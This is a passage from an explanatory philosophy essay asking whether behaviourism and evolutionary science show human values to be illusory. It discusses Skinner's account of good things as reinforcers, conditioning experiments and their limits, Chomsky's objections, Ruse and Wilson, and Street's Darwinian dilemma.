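# Can science show that human values are illusory? Skinner's behaviourism and the problem of self-reference

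## What Skinner said about values, and what "illusory" could mean

B. F. Skinner (1904–1990) was an American psychologist who studied how the consequences of an action change the likelihood that an animal or a person will repeat it. He became known for his laboratory work on pigeons. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), a book for general readers, he argued that the principles he had found in the laboratory also cover human conduct, including what people praise, condemn and call good. On this view, questions of value belong to the science of behaviour. Some critics took Skinner to mean that human values are illusory. They replied that no scientist can consistently hold this, because scientists decide which evidence deserves trust by making value judgements, which are claims that something is good, bad, right or wrong, or that someone ought to do or believe it.

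Whether the reply succeeds depends on what Skinner claimed. The word "illusory" fits his statements about value less well than his statements about freedom.

### Reinforcement and radical behaviourism

In operant conditioning, the consequences of an action change how often an animal or person repeats it. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. The philosopher William Rottschaefer (1995), in *B.F. Skinner and the Grand Inquisitor*, explains the terms with a dog and its owner. The owner pets the dog whenever it rolls over, so it rolls over more often. The petting is a positive reinforcer because the behaviour produces it. On the leash, the dog learns to walk at the owner's pace because that stops the collar from digging into its neck. The pressure of the collar is a negative reinforcer because the dog does more of whatever removes or avoids it. A smack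 for running off is punishment, which makes a behaviour less frequent, if it works at all. People often use "negative reinforcement" to mean punishment, which leads them to misread Skinner's definition of "bad".

These definitions do not involve pleasure. To find out whether something is a reinforcer, an experimenter counts how often the behaviour occurs with it and without it. Whether something is a reinforcer also varies with circumstances. Skinner (1971) points out in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* that food reinforces the behaviour of a hungry organism.

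Radical behaviourism is the philosophy of psychology that Skinner built around this research. It explains behaviour, including thinking and speaking, by a person's genetic endowment and history of consequences, without appealing to an inner agent who decides. Radical behaviourists need not deny inner life. The B. F. Skinner Foundation (2022), which posts short extracts from his books, quotes him as saying that "it would be foolish to deny the existence of that private world". Skinner accepted that thoughts and feelings occur, but he treated them as further things to explain, not as explanations of other behaviour. For example, observers may say that a man resists a government because he has a philosophy of freedom. Skinner argued that they have inferred the philosophy from the resistance, so they cannot use it to explain the resistance until they have also explained the philosophy.

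### Good things as reinforcers

In Chapter 6 of *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, "Values", Skinner rejects the view that values lie outside science because scientists can establish facts but not how people feel about them. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's (2021) extracts from the chapter, he grants that a fact differs from what a person feels about it, but adds that "the latter is a fact also". On the same page, he writes that "Good things are positive reinforcers." He says the things people call bad are all negative reinforcers, and that escaping or avoiding them is reinforcing. A hot sun is bad in this sense for someone who moves into the shade, finds relief, and does the same the next time.

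Skinner concluded from this that physicists and biologists can usually study a thing without considering its value, but that its reinforcing effects are a subject for behavioural scientists. He therefore called their field, to the extent that it deals with operant reinforcement, "a science of values". Rottschaefer (1982) suggests in *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory* that the phrase could mean either that ethics has its foundation in the psychology of operant behaviour or, more strongly, that ethics is that psychology. Skinner told him in private correspondence that he preferred the weaker reading, though only because he was uneasy about the practices of a philosophical discipline.

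Skinner rejected the common view that a thing is good because it feels good. He argued from an analysis of wanting, in which a person who wants to get warm is one who will move to a warm place when he can. That person presumably feels cold, and may feel other things, but Skinner denied that any such feeling is why he moves. The past consequences of moving made him more likely to move again, and the same circumstances produced the condition he feels.

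Skinner treated religious devotion in the same way. In a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2021), he wrote that a person supports a religion because of the contingencies, or dependable relations between behaviour and its consequences, that a religious agency arranges. Other people then teach the person to call what he feels "devotion". Skinner explained the loss of values similarly. The psychologist Abraham Maslow had collected names for this condition, including anomie, emptiness and hopelessness. Skinner thought that these names referred to feelings, but that such people lacked "effective reinforcers", so anyone who wanted to help them should change their circumstances.

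Skinner's account is somewhat unsteady about what ultimately grounds value. Rottschaefer reads Skinner as holding that nutritious food reinforces because it keeps an organism functioning well and ultimately serves the survival of the species, and that its taste is at most a clue to this. On this reading, evolution is the final ground of value. The psychologist John Staddon, in *Values*, thinks that Skinner vacillated, sometimes writing as if values were just reinforcers and sometimes judging them from an evolutionary viewpoint. These two standards can conflict, as Skinner's own examples show. He listed gambling and alcohol among the genuine reinforcers that a government can use to keep people within its reach, with bad results for them later on.

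### The person, other people and the culture

Skinner distinguished three levels of goods, and this distinction partly deals with such cases. One level is the goods of the individual, such as food, shelter and relief from pain, which reinforce a person because of his species and the life he has led.

Skinner also had to explain why anyone acts for the good of others, and his answer was that other people arrange consequences for it. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 19*, an extract from his 1953 textbook, describes how a group may reinforce its members for telling the truth, helping others and returning favours. He wrote there that the Golden Rule is a generalised statement of the behaviour that the group supports in this way. He took the same view of rules and laws in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, where he said that a rule includes a statement of the prevailing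 contingencies. On this view, a parent who tells a child that she ought to tell the truth is partly informing her of how people treat those who do and those who do not.

For Skinner, the good of the culture is its survival. He used "culture" to mean a group's characteristic practices, and he compared a culture's history to that of a species. A culture that helps its members get what they need and avoid danger helps them survive and pass it on. In a later preface to the book, quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 11*, he said that a culture is selected by what its practices contribute to the group's survival.

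Skinner also used survival as a standard for judging practices, and he had proposed it long before 1971. In *Science and Human Behavior*, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014) has put online, he wrote that a scientific analysis may lead people to resist the more immediate attractions of freedom, justice, knowledge or happiness when they consider the long run. He wrote that people object to slavery because it is wrong or offends human dignity, but that someone designing a culture might consider instead that it makes the enslaved less effective and has serious effects on other members of the group. He meant more than bare survival. Rottschaefer lists the aims Skinner set for a designer of cultures, which include civil order, medical care, a healthy environment, institutions of learning, respect for tradition and a willingness to experiment with new practices.

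Skinner offered no argument that would move a person who does not care about any of this. He imagined someone asking why it should matter to him whether a given economic system lasts. Skinner thought there was only one honest reply, which begins, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extract, "There is no good reason why you should be concerned". He added that if a culture has not convinced its members that there is a reason, so much the worse for the culture.

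### Four meanings of "illusory"

Someone who says that values are illusory may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can have no bearing on the others.

Calling values illusory could mean that no value judgement is true. Philosophers have developed this claim into error theory, according to which people who make value judgements mean to state facts, but the judgements are all false because there are no such facts. Similarly, people who accused their neighbours of witchcraft meant to state facts, but every accusation was false because there are no witches. Moral realism is the opposing view that some value judgements are true independently of what anyone thinks of them.

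A much milder claim is that values are real but different from what people supposed. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that heat was a fluid. Physicists later identified it with the motion of particles, without denying that fires are hot. Ethical naturalists hold that values exist and are natural facts that the sciences can study. A naturalist can think that most people are badly mistaken about what goodness is and still agree with them that friendship is good.

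Some people who call values illusory mean that values do not cause behaviour. Suppose a man gives to charity and explains that he values generosity. If his upbringing and the presence of his neighbours fully account for the gift, his explanation is wrong. Generosity may still be good, because the claim is only about why he acted.

Finally, "illusory" can mean that values depend on the valuer, as when spinach is good to one diner and not to another. There can still be facts about such values. Whether a plant is poisonous depends on the species that eats it, but a botanist who reports that it kills cattle is reporting a fact. Moral realism would be false if values depended on people's opinions about them, but it may still be true if they depend on people's bodies and histories.

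### Which of these Skinner held

Skinner's definition of "good" commits him to the view that values are real but different from what people supposed. If good things are positive reinforcers, then good things exist, because positive reinforcers do, and it is true that food is good for a hungry person. Rottschaefer therefore classes Skinner as an ethical naturalist, and adds that the everyday view Skinner opposed, that the good is whatever feels good, is also naturalistic. The definition seems to reduce goodness to positive reinforcement, much as heat is reduced to motion. Philosophers dispute whether this reduction is correct. If it is not, Skinner's theory of goodness is false, but there could still be good things.

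Error theory is harder to rule out entirely. In *Science and Human Behavior* Skinner wrote that there is no reason to suppose that any practice is always right or wrong regardless of the circumstances. He was denying that any rule holds without exception, which a moral realist can also deny. In the same passage he wrote that what remains to be decided, once people have used all the help that science and practical experience provide, is not the realm of the value judgement but "the realm of guessing". He was rejecting a separate source of knowledge about values, as any naturalist would.

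Two other remarks matter more. Skinner admitted that there is no good reason to care about a culture's survival. And in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* (2021), he calls the phrase "having to be good" an "expendable honorific". He explained that in a culture that did not use punishment, nobody would ever "have" to do anything, except where the physical environment punishes. Skinner seems to have thought that "ought" and "must" mean nothing beyond the consequences that people or nature attach to behaviour. Many people use those words for a requirement that binds a person whatever the consequences. If there is no such requirement, what they say is false to that extent. This position would combine an error theory of unconditional obligation with a naturalist theory of the good. Skinner did not state it himself; it is an inference from his remarks.

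Skinner denied that values cause behaviour if "values" means inner possessions such as preferences and convictions, but if it means reinforcers, they are among the main causes of behaviour in his system. When we change the consequences of alternative courses of action, he wrote, "we do not change something called a preference"; we change only the relative strengths of the responses. Rottschaefer gives the example of a person who does not pour a toxic liquid down the drain, although it would be convenient and nobody would find out. On a Skinnerian account, clean water has become more reinforcing for this person than saved time. Skinner held that behaviour "cannot really be affected by anything which follows it", so the consequences of similar past acts, rather than a future good, affect what a person does.

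Skinner accepted that values depend on the valuer. As Rottschaefer describes Skinner's view, goodness is a relation between a thing and a person. North Americans, for example, find football more reinforcing than soccer, and South Americans the reverse. But a person's opinion does not determine what reinforces his behaviour. He may be sure that flattery has no effect on him and be wrong. Rottschaefer also argues that Skinner's account is objective in a strong sense, because some reinforcers are common to the whole species whatever its members believe, want or choose.

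By the definition of moral realism given above, that would make Skinner a kind of realist, though most of his critics did not see him as one. The argument needs some caution because Skinner's definition covers anything that reinforces anyone, including the suffering that reinforces a sadist. To exclude such cases, Rottschaefer relies on the idea that a science of values deals with reinforcers general to the species, but Skinner's definition contains no such restriction.

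### The autonomous agent, and why critics heard more

Skinner plainly treated "autonomous man", the inner agent whom people credit with originating their behaviour, as a fiction. On what he called the prescientific view, a person's behaviour is at least to some extent his own achievement. As psychologists learn more about the effects of the environment, he argued, they have less reason to attribute any part of behaviour to such an agent. He coined the word "de-homunculizes" to describe how science removes this little man inside. Dignity, in the sense of the credit people earn by what they do, also diminishes as these effects become known, because people give most credit when they cannot see what led a person to act well. Skinner described admiration as a social practice that makes up for defective control.

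Skinner does use the word "illusion" in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*. In the chapter before "Values", he refers to "the illusion that freedom and dignity are respected when control seems incomplete" (p. 96, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extract). He is criticising the belief that a teacher or a government leaves people free by controlling them weakly, and is not discussing whether anything is good.

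Skinner did not even reject freedom altogether. He described it as "a matter of contingencies of reinforcement", by which he mainly meant the absence of control through threats and pain. He credited the writers who had roused people against tyrants with an essential contribution to ending many such practices. But he complained that they defined freedom as a feeling, and so had nothing to offer the happy slave, who lives under a system so well designed that no one revolts. He called such a system "the real threat", which would be odd if he thought all values were illusory.

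Critics nevertheless had grounds for their reading. People value freedom and dignity, and some value freedom above everything else. To them, a book that proposes to go beyond both looks like an attack on values, whatever its sixth chapter contains. The review of *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* in The Harvard Crimson (1971) summed up the book's argument by calling freedom "an illusory concept", because no man is autonomous. The linguist Noam Chomsky, in the essay reprinted at chomsky.info (1971), observed that Skinner "appears to be attacking fundamental human values" and that some critics condemned science itself as a result. The encyclopedia entry from EBSCO is more exact. It refers to illusions about free will and moral autonomy, which Skinner wanted to be rid of because he thought they stood in the way of a technology that could eliminate harmful behaviour.

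Some critics also argued that if free choice is an illusion, value is too. Rottschaefer sets out this argument on behalf of a libertarian, meaning here someone who believes in free choice. The libertarian points out that Skinner urges people to pursue what is good for the species in the long run, and argues that this makes sense only if they can choose. If they cannot, his science of values has no application. A Skinnerian will answer that advice is one more event that can change what people do, and that acting under positive reinforcement is all the freedom anyone ever had. The two sides disagree about whether value presupposes free choice. A reader who assumes that it does will take a denial of free choice for a denial of value, but Skinner did not share that assumption.

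Skinner's definition of "good" was also misunderstood. The philosopher Gilbert Fulmer wrote in 1976 that for Skinner values are "nothing more than the way people feel about facts". Rottschaefer rightly rejects this, since Skinner took great care to separate reinforcers from feelings. Fulmer's phrase "nothing more than" shows how a reduction can sound like a dismissal even to a professional reader.

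Skinner's impatience with questions about values did not help his case. Staddon quotes him as complaining that "quibbling about the word improve is itself not a useful practice", and concludes that the problem of values held little interest for him. Skinner was already sure of his views and thought the hard part was putting them into practice. When people asked him to justify wanting a culture to survive, he explained how cultures bring their members to want it, and some of them understandably concluded that he thought there was nothing to justify.

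## What conditioning experiments show about where values come from

Skinner's account of value assumes that consequences shape what people say and prefer in daily life, much as they shape how often a rat presses a lever. He worked almost entirely with rats and pigeons, so most of the direct evidence about people comes from other psychologists. Some used agreement or praise to change what people said, and others used rewards to change how psychiatric patients spent their days. Consequences clearly changed behaviour in some of this work, but a few of the best-known results are weaker than they first appear, and others do not fit a simple rule that rewards strengthen whatever they follow.

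### Opinions in conversation

In Verplanck's *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955), 17 students on a psychology course held ordinary conversations with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, who did not know they were in an experiment. Topics ranged from dates and vacations to Marxism and Liberace. For the first ten minutes, the student only counted the statements that the other person began with a phrase such as "I think" or "It seems to me", keeping the tally in what looked like doodles. For the next ten minutes, the student agreed with every such statement or paraphrased it. For the last ten, the student either disagreed with each opinion or stayed silent.

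Among the 17 people who had this treatment, opinions made up a median of 32% of all statements at first, 56% when the student agreed or paraphrased, and 33% afterwards. The other seven had agreement, then silence, then agreement again, so that Verplanck could rule out a simple effect of time. Their medians were 57%, 30% and 60%. All 24 people gave a larger share of opinions during reinforcement. If a rise and a fall had been equally likely, all 24 would have risen by chance in about one in 17 million such experiments. People did not make more statements overall, and none gave any sign of noticing what the student was doing.

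Those odds don't show whether the students counted correctly, and the students knew what the experiment was supposed to find. Verplanck considered whether they had made up data, but rejected the idea because of their previous work and the consistency of the results. He also doubted that their expectations had much effect on what they heard as an opinion, though he wanted someone to repeat the study with tape recordings. Azrin, Holz and colleagues (1973) gave more grounds for suspicion in *The control of the content of conversation through reinforcement*, a reprint of a 1961 paper. Their student experimenters also reported the effect, but some turned out to have departed from the procedure or invented results.

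This does not show that Verplanck's students cheated, but it makes his confidence in them harder to share. Honest students could also have made mistakes. In *Biasing Effects of Investigators* (1997), Ralph Rosnow and Robert Rosenthal report that recording errors in a small set of readily available experiments favoured the researchers' hypotheses more than expected by chance.

Even if the counts were right, they measured how often people voiced opinions, not which opinions they held. When students disagreed with them, some people cited facts to support what they had said, which does not suggest that they had changed their minds. Verplanck himself noted that few of the conversations touched on anything the speakers felt deeply about. Levin and Shapiro (1962), in *The operant conditioning of conversation*, used reinforcement to control the order in which members of a group spoke, but speaking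 order has even less to do with anyone's values.

Some later studies came closer to showing a change in values. According to EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning*, researchers have changed people's attitudes with similar kinds of reinforcement. In a 1965 study, the psychologist Chester Insko had interviewers telephone students in Hawaii about a proposed local festival. The interviewers said "good" to some students when they answered favourably and to others when they answered unfavourably. About a week later, on a questionnaire that seemed unrelated, the students who had been reinforced for favourable answers were more favourable to the festival than the others. A mild opinion about a festival is only a modest example of a value, but the change lasted beyond the conversation.

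### Token economies

Psychiatric wards allowed a stricter test, because staff could control the consequences of patients' behaviour for weeks. In the early 1960s the psychologists Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin set up a token economy at a state hospital in Anna, Illinois. Staff gave long-stay patients tokens for looking after themselves and for work such as cleaning or serving meals. Patients could exchange the tokens for goods from a ward shop, more privacy or time off the ward.

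In one experiment, published in 1965, 44 patients earned tokens by working. Staff then gave them tokens every day whether they worked or not, and they almost stopped working. When tokens depended on work again, the patients went back to it. They had tokens throughout, so the change must have come from the link between working and payment. In another experiment, patients chose the job they liked best, and most of them left it when only a different job earned tokens. Other institutions adopted the method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* lists it among the practical results of the behaviourist movement.

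The token experiment is good evidence that consequences control conduct, and it includes a clear case of an acquired value. Tokens are useless in themselves, but the patients came to want them because they could buy things such as privacy and time off the ward. Behaviourists call such a thing a conditioned reinforcer, and money is the everyday example. It is harder to say whether the patients acquired any other value. They had presumably wanted privacy and time off the ward before the experiment began, and they do not seem to have come to value the work, since they stopped doing it when it no longer earned tokens.

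Skinner could answer that to value work is to find it reinforcing, and that nothing on the ward had made the work reinforcing without tokens. This answer is consistent, but it relies on his definition of value, which the experiment does not test. The staff also could not use the experiment to determine which behaviour deserved tokens, so they had to decide that on other grounds.

### Limits found in animals

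Keller and Marian Breland had worked with Skinner before they started a business training animals for shows and advertisements. Their paper *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes animals that learned a trick for food and then got worse at it. A raccoon learned to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" began to drop them on the way, root at them and toss them in the air.

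The Brelands used the term "instinctive drift" for a change they saw in trained raccoons and pigs, which began to treat objects the way they treat food. This behaviour delayed the animals' meals or made them miss meals altogether. A rule that behaviour becomes more frequent when food follows it cannot explain why behaviour that postponed food took over.

The psychologist David Palmer, in his 2012 foreword to a reissue of Skinner's *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), reports that Skinner found the Brelands' conclusions "plausible, and not disturbing". Skinner added that conditioned behaviour could also interfere with instinctive behaviour, and cited behaviour shaped in the laboratory that disrupted normal eating. Palmer thinks critics overlooked the role of genes in Skinner's account, partly because Skinner could train pigeons to do arbitrary things so quickly that reinforcement seemed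 limited only by the animal's body.

John Garcia and Robert Koelling found a different limit in 1966. They let rats drink flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click at every lick. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a drug and gave others electric shocks. When they later tested the flavour separately from the light and click, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while the rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

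All the rats had been exposed to both kinds of signal, so experience alone does not explain why they learned about one and not the other. They were predisposed to connect illness with taste, and pain with sights and sounds. If people have similar biases, some likes and aversions will be easy to instil and others very hard, whatever a designer of cultures arranges. Skinner's broad thesis about genes and environment can accommodate this, but only because it leaves open how much each contributes, which researchers had to find out by experiment.

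### Whether people know what is happening

A further difficulty with human participants is that they may work out what the experimenter wants and decide to go along with it. In the 1950s the psychologist Joel Greenspoon reported that people who were saying words aloud said more plural nouns if he murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural. They seemed to be learning without knowing it. According to EBSCO, later studies mostly replicated the result, but the response was stronger in people who knew that reinforcement was on offer. When Don Dulany questioned participants more closely in 1961, none could state the rule about plural nouns, but many had formed a hypothesis that was nearly as useful, which was that they should keep listing things of the same kind. Someone who follows "diamonds" with "rubies" and "pearls" produces a run of plural nouns.

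Verplanck also had trouble with Greenspoon's effect. He reports in *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior* that most students in an introductory laboratory class failed to produce it with any of their subjects. The few who succeeded struck him as the best-looking and most socially acceptable. He got steadier results when the student told people to work for points, signalled by pencil taps, and then reinforced a movement, such as touching the chin, without naming it. Many people did not become conditioned without instructions that made them respond to the signal, though Verplanck saw some settle into the rewarded movement without being able to say what earned them points.

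In 1974 the psychologist William Brewer reviewed research of this kind in a paper titled *There Is No Convincing Evidence for Operant or Classical Conditioning in Adult Humans*. He relied on experiments that separated what people had experienced from what they believed. In some, a signal had regularly come before an electric shock, and the experimenter then told people that there would be no more shocks. Their bodily reactions to the signal usually fell at once, although if the reactions were conditioned, they should have declined gradually over many trials without shock. Brewer concluded that conditioning procedures give adults information, which they use as they see fit.

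Verplanck had already given a behaviourist reply in *Unaware of where's awareness* (1962). He argued that whether operant conditioning has occurred depends on whether behaviour changes when reinforcement begins and ends, not on what the subject says about it. A later version of the paper, *Verbal concept "Mediators" as simple operants*, describes "awareness" as a label for "an explanatory dead end". By the behaviourist definition of operant conditioning, Verplanck is right that a person can be conditioned and know it. But Brewer was asking how the change in behaviour comes about, which the definition does not explain.

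To explain where values come from, we need to know whether approval has changed a person's values or only what she says. Suppose a new employee notices that her colleagues warm to her when she praises thrift, and she starts praising it. If she does this because she wants them to like her, she is acting on a value she already had, and she may not care about thrift at all. If their approval has made her care about thrift without her realising it, she has acquired a new value. A count of how often she praises thrift would be the same in both cases.

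### Rewards that reduced interest

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published an experiment with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate if they would draw. Other children received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest drew without getting one. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out during free play, and observers recorded how much each child used them. Children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing with the pens, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received the surprise certificate.

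Lepper and his colleagues thought that the promise had given the children a new explanation of their behaviour. A child who draws to get a certificate may conclude that enjoyment is not her reason for drawing. Behaviourists objected that nobody had shown the certificate to be a reinforcer in their sense. The objection is fair by their definition, but the definition has a weakness. If any reward that fails to strengthen behaviour is by definition not a reinforcer, no result can count against the claim that reinforcers strengthen behaviour. An experimenter can avoid this by showing that something works as a reinforcer in one setting and predicting its effects in another, but such predictions sometimes fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even food may have no observable effect on how often a hungry animal responds.

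The result has held up for rewards like those Lepper and his colleagues used, but not for all rewards. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments in 1994 and found that rewards did not generally reduce interest, though it fell slightly when people expected a tangible reward just for doing a task. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan disputed their methods and combined 128 experiments in 1999. They found that expected tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on interesting tasks by roughly a third of a standard deviation, while praise increased it. In 2001, Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko revised the earlier analysis, separating interesting tasks from dull ones. They also found that expecting a tangible reward reduced interest in interesting tasks when the reward did not depend closely on how well people did, but that rewards increased interest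 in dull tasks.

The two camps still disagreed about how much the loss matters in schools and workplaces, but on both sides' figures, a reward can get someone to do something today and leave them less inclined to do it for its own sake next week. How much people come to value an activity therefore depends partly on how they understand the reward, as well as on how much they receive.

### Chomsky's objection

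Skinner's general claims went far beyond these experiments. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* he wrote that environmental contingencies could almost entirely explain the achievements of artists, writers, statesmen and scientists. In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, Chomsky (1971) distinguished such claims from Skinner's experimental work, which he was not criticising, and said that the book presented no evidence for them. Chomsky wrote that a physicist who announced that windmills would meet all future energy needs would have to produce some evidence, but that a psychologist making comparable claims about behaviour did not have to.

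Chomsky also thought that evidence was irrelevant, because Skinner's statements were clearly false if "reinforce" had its laboratory sense and, if taken loosely, said in worse words what everyone already knew. Skinner had translated "You should read *David Copperfield*" as a statement that reading the novel will reinforce you. Chomsky thought this could only mean that you will enjoy it, in which case laboratory findings about reinforcement have no bearing on the advice. He also rejected Skinner's analysis of wanting something as acting to get it when one can. He replied that people act from duty without wanting to, and that conscience stops them from doing things they want to do.

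Chomsky also criticised Skinner's claim that we change verbal behaviour and not opinions. If that were so, he wrote, forcing someone to say repeatedly, under threat of torture, that the earth stands still would change that person's opinion. Skinner described persuasion as pointing to stimuli associated with good consequences, which left out the reasoning. If his account were correct, an argument would be just as persuasive with its steps in a random order. A doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking has to show that smoking leads to cancer, not just mention the two together.

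Chomsky's points about opinion and persuasion are hard to answer, and they expose a gap in Verplanck's experiment, which counted statements of opinion and could not show whether anyone had been convinced. His dilemma is less convincing as a general rule. He says, for instance, that Skinner cannot have meant that a reinforcing hobby makes the behaviour leading to it more frequent. But Skinner may well have meant that, and an experimenter could test it by making access to the hobby depend on some other activity. Ayllon and Azrin ran tests of this kind on their ward. A literal reading of Skinner is often a hypothesis that nobody had tested, rather than a false or empty claim.

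Skinner also said more about persuasion than Chomsky allowed. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement* he distinguished behaviour shaped directly by its consequences from behaviour that follows a rule, such as advice or instructions. Palmer's example is a driver who has never been to Boston but gets there on the first attempt with a map, having learned to follow directions because doing so has worked before. This explains why someone might take a doctor's advice without first suffering the consequences of ignoring it, but not how people understand a sentence they have never heard or tell a good argument from a bad one. Chomsky complained that Skinner's followers appealed here to "similarity" with familiar sentences without saying what made the sentences similar.

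### Interpretation beyond the laboratory

Skinner never claimed to have tested most of what he said about human affairs. In the preface to *Contingencies of Reinforcement* he wrote that people already know a great deal about human behaviour from watching it all their lives, and that these familiar facts need interpreting in the light of a scientific analysis. He had taken this approach in *Verbal Behavior* (1957), his book on language. According to a summary published by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014), the "well-known facts" in that book came from informal observation and the work of language scholars, while the principles came from his laboratory. Palmer adds that early drafts included experimental data wherever possible, but that Skinner dropped the data when he saw how far his analysis went beyond it.

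Skinner defended the practice by comparing it with geophysics. Nobody can visit the earth's core, so geophysicists explain what they find near the surface with laws established by testing materials under heat and pressure in a laboratory. They assume that similar conditions hold deep underground. Skinner said he was doing the same with the principles of reinforcement. He admitted that neither account could be proved at present, but thought both preferable to accounts without experimental support. Palmer argues that much of cosmology, geology and evolutionary biology is interpretation of this kind, and that interpretation differs from speculation because it uses only principles already established by experiment.

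This answers the complaint that Skinner was being unscientific whenever he went beyond his data, since scientists in other fields do so all the time. But geophysicists can check their interpretations. A theory of the core has consequences for how earthquake waves travel through the planet, and measurements of the waves can contradict it. Someone who explains a woman's courage by her history of reinforcement usually has no record of that history, and if she had been a coward he could have supposed a different one. Such an interpretation shows that reinforcement could have produced her courage but gives little reason to think that it did. The principles of reinforcement were also less settled than the comparison with geophysics suggests, because the Brelands, Garcia and Brewer were disputing how widely those principles apply, with Brewer disputing their application to adult humans.

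### From origin to error

Conditioning experiments can show how someone acquired a preference and what would change it. The evidence is quite strong when the experimenter removes a consequence and then restores it, as Ayllon and Azrin did. But none of these experiments measured whether a preference was correct. A schoolteacher may use gold stars to get a child to learn that seven eights are fifty-six. The stars fully explain why the child says it, but seven eights are still fifty-six. Likewise, if a parent's praise has made the child value honesty, that does not show that honesty is worthless.

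Concluding that the preference is mistaken requires a further premise about how its cause relates to its correctness. Garcia and Koelling's rats are a simple example. Some of them avoided sweet water because they had become ill after drinking it, but X-rays had caused the illness. If we treat the rats' aversion as a sign that the water is harmful, it is a false sign, because the process that produced it had nothing to do with whether the water was harmful. We can say this only because we know what makes water harmful and can check the aversion against that knowledge. If we did not know whether the water was safe, learning about the X-rays would give us a reason to stop relying on the aversion, but no reason to think that the water was safe.

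An argument of the same form about human values, which philosophers call a debunking argument, would have to show that the consequences that led people to value something have no connection with whether it is good. The experiments do not show this, and Skinner could not accept it as a general claim, because if good things are reinforcers, the history that explains a preference also connects it with what is good.

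## What evolution, brain imaging and surveys add

Conditioning takes place within one lifetime, but Skinner also thought that natural selection had determined which things can reinforce a person. In the mid-1980s the biologist Edward O. Wilson and the philosopher Michael Ruse concluded from this evolutionary history that ethics is an illusion, a conclusion Skinner never stated.

### Ethics as an illusion

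Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, repeats his and Wilson's 1985 claim that ethics is "an illusion put in place by natural selection to make us good cooperators". Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, explain how this illusion could have evolved. Natural selection can favour helping relatives, who carry many of the same genes, and others who will later help in return. But people do not work out the genetic return on each good deed, and they cooperate more reliably if they believe they have a duty to. Ruse and Wilson wrote that genes deceive people into believing in an objective morality that binds everyone, meaning that natural selection favoured the belief because it was useful, whether or not it was true.

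Their evidence concerned "epigenetic rules", which are inherited biases in mental development that make some beliefs and preferences easier to acquire than others. Much of it had little to do with morals. The Dani people of New Guinea, for example, had very few colour words, and volunteers learned an invented set about twice as fast when the words stood for typical blues, greens, yellows and reds as when they stood for shades in between. People also develop phobias of snakes and heights much more readily than of cars or electric sockets, which are now more dangerous to them.

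Ruse and Wilson's best moral example was incest between brothers and sisters. Children who live closely together before the age of about six seldom feel strong sexual attraction to each other as adults, even if they are unrelated. Researchers had found this among children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim, and among Chinese couples in which the bride had grown up in the groom's household. Ruse and Wilson argued that the inhibition evolved because inbreeding produces less healthy children, and that incest taboos are a cultural addition to it.

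This is fairly good evidence about a sexual aversion but weaker evidence about morality, because an aversion explains why few people want to sleep with a sibling but not why people condemn others who do. One example is also a narrow basis for a theory of ethics, and Ruse and Wilson admitted that there is much more to morality than avoiding incest.

Ruse and Wilson nevertheless concluded that no moral truths exist outside human nature. They argued that such truths would be redundant, because people would think about right and wrong exactly as they do now even if there were none. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had already argued in 1977 that moral facts do not help to explain moral beliefs. Ruse and Wilson also imagined an intelligent species whose members feel certain that cannibalism or killing one's parents is right.

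Neither argument shows that there are no external moral truths. As with the rats' aversion to sweet water, a belief's origin may be a reason to stop relying on it, but does not make it false. Ruse and Wilson wrote that if external moral truths exist, perhaps cannibalism is obligatory. In that case moral truths would exist, but people would not know what they are. The imaginary aliens might be mistaken, or cannibalism might be permissible for beings with very different bodies and lives.

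Ruse and Wilson also used "illusion" in a narrower sense than the word suggests. They wrote of an "illusion of objectivity", but they did not want people to give up moral codes and hoped biology would help people agree on better ones. They denied that each person may choose his own code, because the epigenetic rules are much the same in everyone. In effect they held that values depend on the valuer, which is the whole species, and that people are wrong to think otherwise. They explained right action partly by feelings of happiness that come from "positive reinforcers of the brain". Skinner would have accepted the reinforcers but denied that the feelings caused the action.

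### The Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street gave the evolutionary argument a more careful form. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, did not argue that nothing has value. She was attacking realism about value, by which she meant the view that some things are good or bad whatever attitudes anyone takes towards them. Her argument has these steps:

1. Natural selection has had a very large influence on what human beings value.
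2. Realists hold that some truths about value do not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes.
3. Either these truths have some relation to the influence of natural selection or they have none.
4. If they have none, natural selection has pushed people's value judgements in directions unconnected with the truth, and most of those judgements are probably mistaken.
5. If they have some relation, it must be that our ancestors reproduced more successfully because they could recognise truths about value. But there is a better scientific explanation that does not mention such truths.
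6. Realists must therefore accept either that most value judgements are probably mistaken or an inferior scientific explanation.

To support the claim about natural selection, Street lists judgements that people make across many times and cultures, such as that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. Hardly anyone thinks that a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it, and creatures who thought so would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also tend to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks that selection acted on simpler tendencies, such as a bird's pull towards feeding its chicks, and that these influence the judgements people put into words. She does not suppose that anyone inherits a belief about returning favours. If human beings had evolved more like lions, men might have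 felt that they ought to kill infants fathered by other men.

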